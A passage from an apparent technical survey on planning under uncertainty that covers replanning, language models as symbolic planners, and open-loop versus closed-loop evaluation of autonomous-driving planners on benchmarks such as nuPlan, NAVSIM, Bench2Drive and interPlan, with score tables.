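The other test used a model of Baxter, a two-armed robot that rotates the joints of a five-link object. Percassi and colleagues sampled 1,000 starting poses by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, to each of ten starting angles. In this test, the two estimates of the tolerance barely differed. They write that the Baxter plans tend to be robust, but that is hard to reconcile with their chart, where the scale for the probability of reaching the exact goal ends at about 0.3. They also note that the noise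 doesn't represent any physical system.

### Replanning, branching and plans that need no observation

These scores assess a plan before it runs. A robot can also use execution monitoring, in which it compares what it observes with what the plan needs as the plan runs, and computes a new plan when the old one no longer fits. Sometimes it should check a condition well before the action that needs it. Our delivery robot should check for the parcel before it leaves the mailroom because a later step requires the parcel, even though driving doesn't.

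Replanning requires no forecast of what will go wrong, but it takes time. Percassi and colleagues point out that it can require a lot of computation, especially with models that include continuous processes such as traffic flow, and that it can disrupt an operation already under way. Replanning also needs a model that allows for whatever went wrong. If the robot drops a parcel, it can load it again. But after the badge failure, it needs a rule such as "if opening fails twice, treat this door as locked", or it will keep producing the plan that just failed.

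A contingent plan specifies in advance how the robot will respond to what it observes. For example, the robot tries to open a door, checks it, and goes round by the loading bay if it is still shut. The robot can react at once, but a person or program has to foresee each outcome, and ten yes-or-no observations can lead to as many as 1,024 branches. A conformant plan uses no observations and works from every starting state the robot might be in. For example, the robot switches on the badge whether or not the door needs it. Conformant plans are valuable when sensors are poor or communication is slow, but many tasks have no such plan.

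Researchers have argued about how much a planner needs to anticipate unexpected outcomes. FF-Replan, which Yoon, Fern and Givan described in 2007, won the probabilistic track of the 2004 International Planning Competition while ignoring the probabilities during planning. One version assumes that every action has its most likely outcome, and another lets the planner choose among the possible outcomes. In both versions, an ordinary planner called FF finds a plan and the system executes it. If an outcome is unexpected, the system makes a new plan from the resulting state.

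The success of such a simple method was awkward for the field. Little and Thiébaux replied in *Probabilistic Planning vs. Replanning* (2007) that many competition problems were not "probabilistically interesting", because a planner could ignore the probabilities and recover afterwards. They proposed problems where this approach fails. In one, a car may get a flat tyre on any road, and the shortest route has no spare tyres along it while a longer one does. A replanner takes the short route and is stranded if a tyre goes flat.

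Our robot can reach the office in two moves along an open loading dock or six moves down a corridor. Each move has a 20% chance of failing. A failed move on the dock makes the robot fall off and break, while in the corridor the robot's wheels slip and it stays where it was. A planner that assumes each move will have its most likely outcome picks the dock because it takes fewer moves, but the robot arrives only 0.8² = 64% of the time. In the corridor it always arrives eventually, after 6/0.8 = 7.5 moves on average. Replanning can recover from any slip in the corridor but not from a fall off the dock.

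Replanning seems a sensible default when mistakes are reversible and there is time to compute. Reversibility is also the condition that kept a cloned policy's extra loss linear in the length of the task. When an action can't be undone, the planner has to account for the bad outcome before acting, for instance with a robust Markov decision process, which plans against a set of possible outcome probabilities.

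### Two field records

In an early trial of replanning far from any repair crew, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the Deep Space 1 spacecraft during the week of May 17, 1999. Its planner turned mission goals into a schedule, an executive carried it out, and a diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware. Engineers tested the program with simulated faults. When the camera appeared to be stuck on, the current plan failed and the planner produced another that left the camera running. When a thruster appeared to be stuck shut, Remote Agent switched to a control mode that didn't need it.

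The most informative fault was accidental. On the second day, the executive failed to end a period of engine thrust as planned because a missing lock in the code had left two parts of the program waiting for each other. The ground team stopped the run, and a shorter one on May 21 completed the remaining test objectives. Before the flight, Havelund and colleagues had found five errors in part of the executive using SPIN, a program that exhaustively checks possible orderings of events. They later reported that the flight error was of a kind they had already found, but in code they had not checked. Remote Agent recovered from faults in the hardware it had a model of, but it had no model of deadlocks in its own software.

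Simulated faults provide little evidence of how often real ones happen. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, by Thierauf and Scheutz, instead uses dive reports from Sentry, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that surveys the deep sea for scientists. The dives, numbered 300 to 750, cover about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 kilometres.

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issue before, during or after | 253 | 56.9% |
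| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
| Aborted mid-dive | 24 | 5.4% |
| All reviewed dives | 445 | 100% |

Although 192 dives (43%) had at least one "failure event", which Thierauf and Scheutz define as any departure from the anticipated plan, 168 of those dives still completed their main objectives. The figures are less useful for judging Sentry's own planning because they combine recoveries by on-board software with recoveries by human operators. They also count a change of plan because of bad weather as a failure event.

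Hardware faults were the most common cause, ahead of software, environment and human error, but they did not account for a majority. This breakdown is less certain than the totals. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, classified the written reports and agreed on 264 of 387 judgements (68%). The researchers settled the other 123 by hand.

On dive 510, a methane sensor mounted outside Sentry caused so much uneven drag that the vehicle wandered off its survey lines at speeds above 0.6 m/s. It finished the survey, and the operators limited later surveys to 0.6 m/s. In effect, they had discovered a missing precondition and added it to the model. Thierauf and Scheutz want vehicles to do this themselves by linking each fault to the conditions under which it occurs, so that a task planner can avoid those conditions. They have not yet built and tested that system on Sentry.

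### Language models as planners

Language models can reduce some of the work of writing a domain model because they can accept a task in ordinary prose. They output named actions such as "load parcel", unlike vision-language-action models, which output robot movements. Researchers disagree about whether language models plan or mostly rely on familiar words.

PlanBench, a benchmark that Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses renamed domains to test whether language models rely on familiar words when they plan. Its Blocksworld tasks ask for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes Mystery Blocksworld as a version with the same dynamics but renamed objects and predicates, which removes the hints in the vocabulary. A symbolic planner performs identically on both versions, so if a language model does worse on the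 renamed one, it was getting help from the words.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B on the same 40 Blocksworld problems with different names. The model produced valid plans for 67.5% of the problems with ordinary names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. The shortest solutions stayed the same. The model answered every problem, so the whole drop came from malformed or inapplicable actions. The sample is small, though, and Qwen 2.5-72B is old by 2026 standards.

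Stronger models depend much less on names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, to the comparison. They then replaced every name with a random string. A validation program checked every plan.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
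|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

These tasks are also far larger than PlanBench's. Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, while PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. In its visible reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised famous puzzles in four of the eight domains despite the random names, which could have helped it, but it lost only seven tasks in total in the other four. These results contradict the old claim that language models can't plan. Classical planners still use far less computation, with a limit here of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, and they are clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

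All of these tests give the system a correct and complete description of the actions, so they measure whether it can plan within a model. Even a perfect score would not show what happens when the model is wrong. The validation program has the same limit. It checks a plan against the written model, so it would accept our robot's route through the door without a badge.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) evaluates four language models on 50 tasks, ten of them impossible. In the offline version, a model had to return a whole plan or declare the goal unreachable. In the online version, which is closer to real use, it acted step by step and could query the current state before each action, but a single inapplicable action ended the attempt.

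The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline but only 40% online. The online version is no harder in principle, because an agent can retrieve the task description, work out the full plan as it would offline, and then execute it. The systems mostly acted without checking the state, and inapplicable actions ended most of the failed attempts. Adding a critic or a memory of earlier mistakes did not improve on the basic agent. The tests included at least one small, older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so these scores may understate what the systems in the previous table would do. But the gap between planning and acting was measured within the same models.

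The systems also recognised an impossible task in fewer than 10% of attempts, although they almost never gave up on a solvable one. A delivery robot that failed this way at a locked door would keep acting when it should report that it can't deliver the parcel, and one wrong action in that setting can end the job.

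## Open-loop and closed-loop tests of driving planners

Researchers can test a driving planner with or without executing its plans. In an open-loop test, they compare the path it proposes with the one a human driver took in a recording, and the recording continues unchanged whatever the planner proposes. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the proposed path, so each plan affects the situation the planner faces next. Open-loop tests are fast and repeatable, but on nuPlan, which offers both kinds, a planner with an excellent open-loop score drove badly in closed-loop tests.

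### How nuPlan builds a test from a recording

Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues at Motional, a robotaxi developer, proposed the benchmark in *nuPlan* (2021). *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the finished version, which draws on human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore.

A simulation lasts 15 seconds and starts from one recorded moment, with every road user at its recorded position and speed. Ten times a second, the planner receives the positions of nearby objects, a map, the state of the traffic lights and a route, and returns a path. A controller converts the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple model of vehicle motion moves the car. The next step starts from the car's new position, which may be far from where the human driver was at that point in the recording.

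The planner gets much cleaner data about its surroundings than it would on the road. Motional's software labelled the objects after the drives, with no time limit, and could use later frames to interpret earlier ones. People annotated the maps. A failure like the one in Tempe, where the software kept reclassifying what it detected, therefore can't arise in the standard test. Karnchanachari and colleagues also left out night driving and heavy rain because those conditions would have degraded the labels. When they added realistic noise to the size and position of detected objects, the score of a learned planner called UrbanDriver fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. But the noise never removed an object or added a false one, and those errors would probably do more harm.

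The traffic-light states are less reliable. The software infers them from how the surrounding traffic moves, and in a hand-labelled sample it identified only 68.7% of the visible lights correctly. These errors matter less than they might because the closed-loop score has no term for running red lights. A planner that runs one loses points only if it also does something else the score penalizes, such as hitting another car or coming close to it.

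### The closed-loop score

For each scenario, nuPlan computes

score = M × (5 · TTC + 5 · progress + 4 · speed + 2 · comfort) / 16

TTC, for time to collision, is 1 if the car always keeps enough time in hand before it would hit something at its present speed and heading, and 0 otherwise. Progress is the distance covered along the route as a share of what the human driver covered. The speed term is 1 for a car that obeys the limit and falls as violations get longer or larger. Comfort is 1 or 0, depending on whether acceleration, jerk and turning stay within bounds taken from human driving. The multiplier M is 0, and wipes out everything else, if the car does any of the following:

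- hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian and is at fault
- hits more than one object, such as a cone or barrier, and is at fault
- leaves the drivable area
- drives more than 6 metres against oncoming traffic
- makes too little progress towards its destination

A single at-fault collision with an object halves the score for a scenario, as does driving between 2 and 6 metres against oncoming traffic. A planner's closed-loop score is its average over all scenarios, and most papers multiply this average by 100.

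For example, a car that covers 80% of the distance the human drove and brakes too sharply once, but does everything else right, scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 0)/16 = 0.81. If it also clips a cone, it scores 0.41, and if it clips a parked car, it scores 0.

The car is at fault if it hits something stopped or in front of it, or hits a car beside it while changing lanes. It is not at fault if another car hits it from behind, so a planner that brakes for no reason can cause a crash while losing little of its score. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics reward conservative driving.

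### The Intelligent Driver Model and PDM-Closed

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula from traffic research for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another vehicle:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap s* combines a minimum distance s₀, a time headway T and an allowance for closing speed. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate, and δ, usually 4, controls how acceleration decreases as the car nears v₀.

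With v₀ = 15 m/s, a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s, the desired gap between two cars that both travel at 10 m/s is 17 metres. If the actual gap is 34 metres, the following car accelerates at about 0.55 m/s². If the car ahead is stationary, the desired gap grows to 52 metres, and at the same distance the following car brakes at about 1.6 m/s².

The formula says nothing about steering. nuPlan's IDM planner simply follows the centre line of its route and lets the formula set its speed. PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues built in 2023, adds a short look ahead:

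1. It finds the centre line of the route and forecasts that every other road user will keep its present speed and heading.
2. It generates 15 proposals by combining three lines (the centre line and one a metre to either side) with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. The IDM controls the speed along each.
3. It simulates the car following each proposal for four seconds, with the same kind of controller and motion model as nuPlan.
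4. It scores the simulated drives for collisions, leaving the road, driving direction, progress, time to collision and comfort.
5. It picks the proposal with the best score. If even that one leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

PDM-Closed has no learned components. It can't change lanes to get round an obstacle because every trajectory it proposes stays within a metre of the centre line.

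### Why the open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree

Dauner and colleagues compared PDM-Closed with PDM-Open, the small network described earlier that drifted off the road. PDM-Open scored 86 out of 100 open-loop but only about 50 closed-loop, while PDM-Closed scored 42 open-loop and about 92 closed-loop. PDM-Open receives no information about other road users, so a planner can evidently predict a human driver's path well without knowing what is in the way.

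The two planners fail for different reasons. PDM-Open's errors compound, which an open-loop test can't detect because the next input always comes from the recorded human drive. PDM-Closed loses open-loop points for driving differently from one particular human. Caesar and colleagues point out that merging now or a little later may be equally right, but a distance measure penalises whichever option isn't in the recording.

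nuPlan's open-loop score is quite strict about this. It counts a path as a miss if it strays more than 6 metres from the human's within 3 seconds, 8 metres within 5 seconds or 16 metres within 8 seconds, and a planner with misses more than 30% of the time gets zero for the scenario. A path that averages just 2.1 m/s (about 5 mph) more than the human's exceeds all three limits, even on an empty road and below the speed limit.

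The two scores also depend on different parts of the path. In a closed-loop test, a new path replaces the old one every tenth of a second, so the car drives only the beginning of each. The open-loop score includes errors up to eight seconds ahead. Dauner and colleagues used this difference in their entry for the 2023 nuPlan challenge by letting a learned model correct only the later part of a mostly rule-based path. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that, among the top four teams, this entry had the lowest open-loop score (0.829) and the highest closed-loop scores (0.928 with replayed traffic and 0.929 with IDM traffic). The team with the best open-loop score, 0.876, scored 0.817 and 0.851 in the same closed-loop tests.

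The closed-loop result should also be discounted somewhat, because PDM-Closed simulates its proposed paths much as the benchmark simulates the car, then picks one with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's. Every planner of this type needs a scoring function, and avoiding collisions is good driving by any standard, but a planner designed around a different comfort limit could lose points without driving worse. The plain IDM planner, which neither simulates nor scores proposals, trails PDM-Closed by about 19 points on a random set of nuPlan scenarios. It's hard to tell how much of that gap comes from simulating ahead and how much from using a scoring function so similar to the benchmark's.

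*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that sub-scores tied to the human recording are biased against planners that don't imitate people, however well they drive.

### Who drives the other cars

In the simplest simulated traffic, every other vehicle repeats its recorded movements, even if the planner's car is now in its way. Caesar and colleagues cite earlier work in which collisions where replayed vehicles drove into the planner's car accounted for most failures in closed-loop simulation.

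nuPlan's "reactive" mode replaces the other vehicles' recorded motion with the IDM, while pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded paths. IDM cars brake for whatever is ahead of them, but they stay on the centre line and never make room for anyone. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, note that they can't react to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, and warn that such passive traffic can hide a planner's deficiencies and bias rankings. Karnchanachari and colleagues concede that it may favour their own IDM planner, which shares its assumptions.

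Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM cars with a diffusion model that learned from recorded traffic. It drives only the vehicles most likely to interact with the planner's car, and the rest follow the recording. The distribution of time to collision was much closer to that of the recorded traffic than under the IDM. Peng and colleagues then ran the same planners in both kinds of traffic, on a random set of scenarios and a hard one:

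| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM planner (rules) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Replay of the human's path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

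The rule-based planners score lower when a learned model, rather than a formula, controls the other cars. Most of the learned planners score higher, though RasterModel does not. PDM-Closed keeps a narrow lead on the random scenarios but falls behind Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF on the hard ones. So the claim that rule-based planners outperform learned ones on nuPlan depends partly on how the other cars are simulated.

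The last row of the table is the best evidence that IDM traffic distorts the scores. A competent human's recorded path scores 76 among IDM cars, well below PDM-Closed, and 94 among learned ones. A replayed path can't adapt, so it does worse whenever the traffic departs from the recording. The learned traffic comes from a model trained on recordings, and some vehicles still replay them, so it favors any planner that drives like the recorded human. Imitation planners may therefore score higher in it partly because the traffic resembles the recordings, as well as because they handle interactions better.

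Other results fit this reading. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion-Planner scores 90 in replayed traffic, the kind it trained on, and 83 in IDM traffic. The paper's own planner, trained by reinforcement learning, scores 91.3 and 90.6, close to PDM-Closed, which scores 92 or more in both. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC*, Hagedorn and colleagues found that tests in IDM traffic overestimate planner performance, and that switching to learned traffic lowers performance by different amounts for different planners. A test can therefore become harder under one learned traffic model but not under another, so a score from one is no more "real" than a score from the other.

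The averages also don't show how often a planner failed outright. Peng and colleagues report the share of scenarios with a score above zero, which for PDM-Closed in learned traffic is 95.4% on the random set and 80.9% on the hard one. In the rest, about one in 22 random scenarios and one in five hard ones, it crashed, left the road, drove the wrong way or barely moved. Diffusion-Planner did slightly worse on the random set (93.6%) and better on the hard one (84.2%).

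Researchers have begun to report results in both kinds of traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) evaluates a planner that combines planning with prediction. In learned traffic, the planner beat PDM-Hybrid, a descendant of PDM-Closed with a learned correction, by nearly 30% on lane changes from interPlan, a benchmark of rarer situations. Its advantage on nuPlan's hard set was modest.

### Planners that work from camera images

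Closed-loop testing is harder for planners that take camera images, because once the simulated car leaves the recorded path, no recorded image shows what its cameras would see. For years, researchers therefore tested these planners open-loop on nuScenes, a smaller set of recorded drives, mainly by measuring the average distance between the planned and human paths (the L2 error).

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, showed how little open-loop evaluation measured. They trained a simple network on the car's past path, speed and similar readings, with no cameras or laser scans, and its average L2 error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used these sensors. A car's speed and heading are usually enough to predict roughly where it will be in a few seconds, particularly when driving straight. *Is Ego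 Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that when a camera-based planner also receives the car's speed, acceleration and turning as input, those readings dominate the predicted path and the planner makes less use of its images.

Not everyone concluded that open-loop tests are useless. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) blames the choice of test scenes and metrics, and defends open-loop testing as an efficient way to develop planners. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, is largely an attempt to fix those two things. It shows the planner real sensor data from a single moment and asks for a four-second path. It then simulates the car along that path among replayed traffic and computes

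PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 · TTC + 5 · EP + 2 · C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress and C for comfort. The formula comes from the scoring function inside PDM-Closed. A second version adds terms such as traffic-light compliance and doesn't penalise a violation that the human driver also committed. NAVSIM doesn't reward a path for resembling the human's, but it is still open-loop in that the planner gets no feedback on the results of its choices.

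Bench2Drive tests the full loop by generating the camera images with the CARLA simulator. It has 220 short routes and 44 types of interactive scenario. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route after hitting one vehicle and running one red light scores 42, but would score 0 in nuPlan. A separate success rate counts only routes completed without an infraction.

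Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners on both benchmarks, up to about March 2026:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | No at-fault collision | Progress | Bench2Drive driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
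| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 50.5% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50.0% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 31.4% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 29.8% |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16.4% |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM and driving scores is 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order on both. For the old L2 error, which measures distance from a human's path, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score across seven planners, which is not statistically significant. Ranking the planners in their table gives about −0.14 instead, which doesn't change the conclusion. NAVSIM therefore seems to be a much better guide to closed-loop driving than L2 error.

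That correlation comes from only eight planners, though, and its conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the weaker planners, which rank low on both benchmarks. Among the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores, which are the ones a developer would be choosing between, the correlation drops to 0.6. Repeated Bench2Drive runs of the same model can differ by about 5 points, so some of the Bench2Drive ranking may be noise.

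SafeDrive shows the clearest mismatch between the two benchmarks, with the best collision score on NAVSIM but fifth place on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to overcautious driving that is penalized for slowness, but their data don't support this well. SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it on Bench2Drive, and the version of the driving score used in this comparison reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. Compounding error or the reactions of other cars, neither of which NAVSIM can test, could just as well be responsible.

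Open-loop results may be more useful for comparing versions of one design than for comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Waymo report in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a power law as a single family of models grew, but this relationship broke down across different architectures. A developer could use the less demanding open-loop tests to decide whether more training data is helping, and save closed-loop tests for choosing between designs. The highest closed-loop success rate in the wider set of results that Wang and colleagues collected is 71.4%, for a planner called DiffRefiner, so more than a quarter of its short simulated routes ended with an infraction or without reaching the destination.

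## Driving planners in unfamiliar cities, rare situations and under noisy control

nuPlan tests planners in the same four cities where Motional collected the training data, and most of its scenarios are ordinary driving. A planner can score above 90 there without ever having to pass a crash site. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, gave the first clear warning of how little such a score guarantees. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92 on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, but only 42 on interPlan, their new benchmark of rare situations.

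### Rare situations

Hallgarten and colleagues first searched Val14 for hard cases and found few. PDM-Closed scored below 60 in 51 scenarios, but 20 of those scores were due to simulation faults, such as an object appearing right in front of the car. In eight more, the simulated traffic behaved in an unrealistically dangerous way, such as running a red light. In 13, the planner failed at a basic task, such as leaving a stop line. The remaining ten were collisions with pedestrians or merging cars.

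interPlan has 80 hard scenarios, ten of each of eight types, made by adding parked cars, traffic cones, pedestrians, crashed vehicles or a new destination to recorded nuPlan scenes. It adapts nuPlan's closed-loop score so that a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores 0 and required lane changes earn points. None of the planners trained on the altered scenes. The table gives scores for PDM-Closed, the plain IDM planner and DTPP, one of the two best learned planners in the comparison.

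| Situation | PDM-Closed | IDM | DTPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edging past a parked car | 74 | 0 | 10 |
| Overtaking a parked car through the oncoming lane | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Roadworks | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Crash site | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Jaywalkers | 48 | 66 | 44 |
| Lane changes (three traffic densities) | 62 | 61 | 34–40 |
| All 80 scenarios | 42 | 31 | 25 |

PDM-Closed can shift a metre to either side of its lane's centre line, which is often enough to edge past a parked car but not to go round one that blocks the lane. It completed only the easiest of the ten overtakes, which had no oncoming traffic. At crash sites it stopped before the wreck and stayed there. A human driver would see that the crashed cars won't move, but driving datasets contain few or no crashed vehicles from which a planner could learn this. DTPP got past the wreck in at least one case by changing lanes early.

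The jaywalkers step out as the car approaches, in places where a driver might expect them, such as bus stops. Hallgarten and colleagues say PDM-Closed scored low here because it assesses speeds only two seconds ahead. In two scenarios, a collision was already unavoidable once the pedestrian came within that horizon. In a third, the planner swerved past the pedestrians at high speed when it should have stopped.

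Even a score of 42 overstates how well PDM-Closed drove. More than half of its points come from the 30 lane-change scenarios, where it never reached the target lane but earned points for staying safely and comfortably in its own. There is also no usable human score for comparison. A replay of the human's recorded drive scores only 14.76 in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), presumably because the added obstacles weren't there when the person drove.

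*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) reports the best comparable score since then, 74, for a hybrid of a rule-based planner and a small language model that outputs paths. The rule-based planner, RAD, scored 72 alone, and the language model scored 40. RAD extends PDM-Closed by repeating its route search at every step, considering neighbouring lanes (including oncoming ones), and relaxing some driving rules when something blocks the road. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty in these benchmarks is geometric, so being able to change lanes matters more than understanding the scene. That seems right for these 80 scenarios. But they designed RAD around PDM-Closed's known limitations, so its score is better evidence that engineers can fix known failures than that RAD would handle unforeseen situations.

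Higher numbers in other papers may not mean better driving, because there are two versions of interPlan. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists PDM-Closed at 69.64 on the easier version and 41.81 on the harder one. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports 70.87 for a planner that learned by self-play, without human demonstrations. That score is probably from the easier version, where PDM-Closed scores almost as high, because the best imitation planner in the same comparison scored 63.66, far above the imitation planners on the harder version. Reported scores for the same planner also vary. *World Models as Adversaries* gives Flow Planner 61.82 on the easier version, while *GRID-Planner* (2026) gives it 54.83.

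### New cities

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro et al., July 2026) tests planners in cities they were not trained on. It converts drone recordings into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios: 490 from Sindelfingen, 206 from Stuttgart, 205 from Munich, 180 from San Francisco and 101 from Berlin. They contain far more pedestrians and cyclists than typical nuPlan scenes, and some take place in car parks or pedestrian areas. Drones also record road users that would be hidden from a car's sensors, so the simulation still includes these road users when a planner leaves the recorded path.

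The recordings contain no self-driving car, so the software picks an ordinary vehicle and puts the planner in control of it. Canevaro and colleagues discarded scenes in which that vehicle, when replaying its recorded path, was at fault in a collision, left the road or made too little progress. A person checked the remaining scenes.

The planners tested were PDM-Closed, three imitation planners (PlanTF, Diffusion-Planner and PLUTO, which adds a rule-based layer) and CaRL, which was trained with reinforcement learning. In the results below, all other road users replay their recorded movements.

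| Planner | Familiar cities (Val14) | New cities | Scenarios with no at-fault collision | Scenarios with at least 20% of the human's progress | Average progress relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.87 | 72.57 | 89.3% | 91.4% | 83% |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 48.07 | 89.3% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Diffusion-Planner | 89.87 | 37.49 | 78.9% | 63.3% | 49% |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 36.74 | 89.0% | 52.7% | 39% |
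| PlanTF | 84.27 | 34.00 | 86.0% | 52.4% | 36% |
| Replay of the human's path | 96.39 | 90.71 | 100% | 99.8% | 99% |

The last three columns show results in the new cities. Four planners that score within about 4 points of each other on Val14 differ by up to 36 points in these cities. The change is in the same direction as in earlier work summarised in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), where planners moved to a new city without retraining had substantially more collisions and strayed further from the human's path.

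CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed depends heavily on Sindelfingen, which supplies 41% of the scenarios. CaRL scored 73.5 there, while PDM-Closed scored 27.2. Across the other four cities, weighted by scenario count, CaRL averages 71.9 and PDM-Closed 62.8, a lead of 9 points compared with 24.5 overall. In Munich they are almost level, at 57.6 and 57.0. Diffusion-Planner comes third overall but last outside Sindelfingen.

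### Collisions, standing still and gradual decline

Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation planners fail dangerously, the rule-based planner fails by being too cautious, and CaRL's performance declines gradually, but their figures only partly support this.

PDM-Closed mostly fails by not moving. In a third of the scenarios, it covered less than 20% of the human driver's distance. PLUTO and PlanTF failed this way more often, in nearly half of the scenarios. Only Diffusion-Planner had a much higher collision rate, at 21% of scenarios, and it too froze on an empty road in one example. Freezing also happens outside simulation. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) describes two runs of a different diffusion planner on a real vehicle. It finished the course in one run, and in the other it crept along for 72 metres at no more than 0.23 m/s and then stopped.

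Raw collision rates make planners that barely move look safer than they are, because a stationary car has few chances to hit anything. Dividing each planner's collision rate by its average progress gives a rough collision rate per 100 drives as long as the human's, which is 13 for CaRL, 21 for PDM-Closed, 28 for PLUTO, 39 for PlanTF and 43 for Diffusion-Planner. By this measure, the imitation planners are the most dangerous.

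CaRL's progress declines gradually, but it is less clear that its safety does. CaRL caused a collision in about 11% of scenarios, as did PDM-Closed. When the other vehicles reacted to the car, CaRL's collision rate rose to 16%, while PDM-Closed's was 10%.

### Noise in the controls

The other half of *Shift & Drift* disturbs the car's controls. At each step the simulator adds noise to the acceleration and to the rate at which the steering turns:

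applied command = planned command + noise

In the independent version, each noise value is a fresh random draw, σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. In the persistent version (an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process), the noise x carries over from one step to the next:

x_{k+1} = x_k + θ(μ − x_k)Δt + σ√Δt · ε_k

Here Δt is the length of a step, μ is 0 and θ is 2 per second. The θ term pulls the noise back towards zero, so the effect of any one disturbance falls to about 37% after half a second. Canevaro and colleagues intend the first version to represent jitter and the second to represent things like crosswinds or misaligned wheels, though neither is a faithful model of particular hardware. The three strengths have σ at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for acceleration (in m/s²) and at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for steering (in rad/s). These are the Val14 scores with replayed traffic:

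| Planner | No noise | Independent, medium | Persistent, medium | Independent, high | Persistent, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 87.2 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 79.8 | 72.1 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 89.9 | 77.5 | 68.0 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 68.8 | 54.5 | 52.0 | 42.7 |

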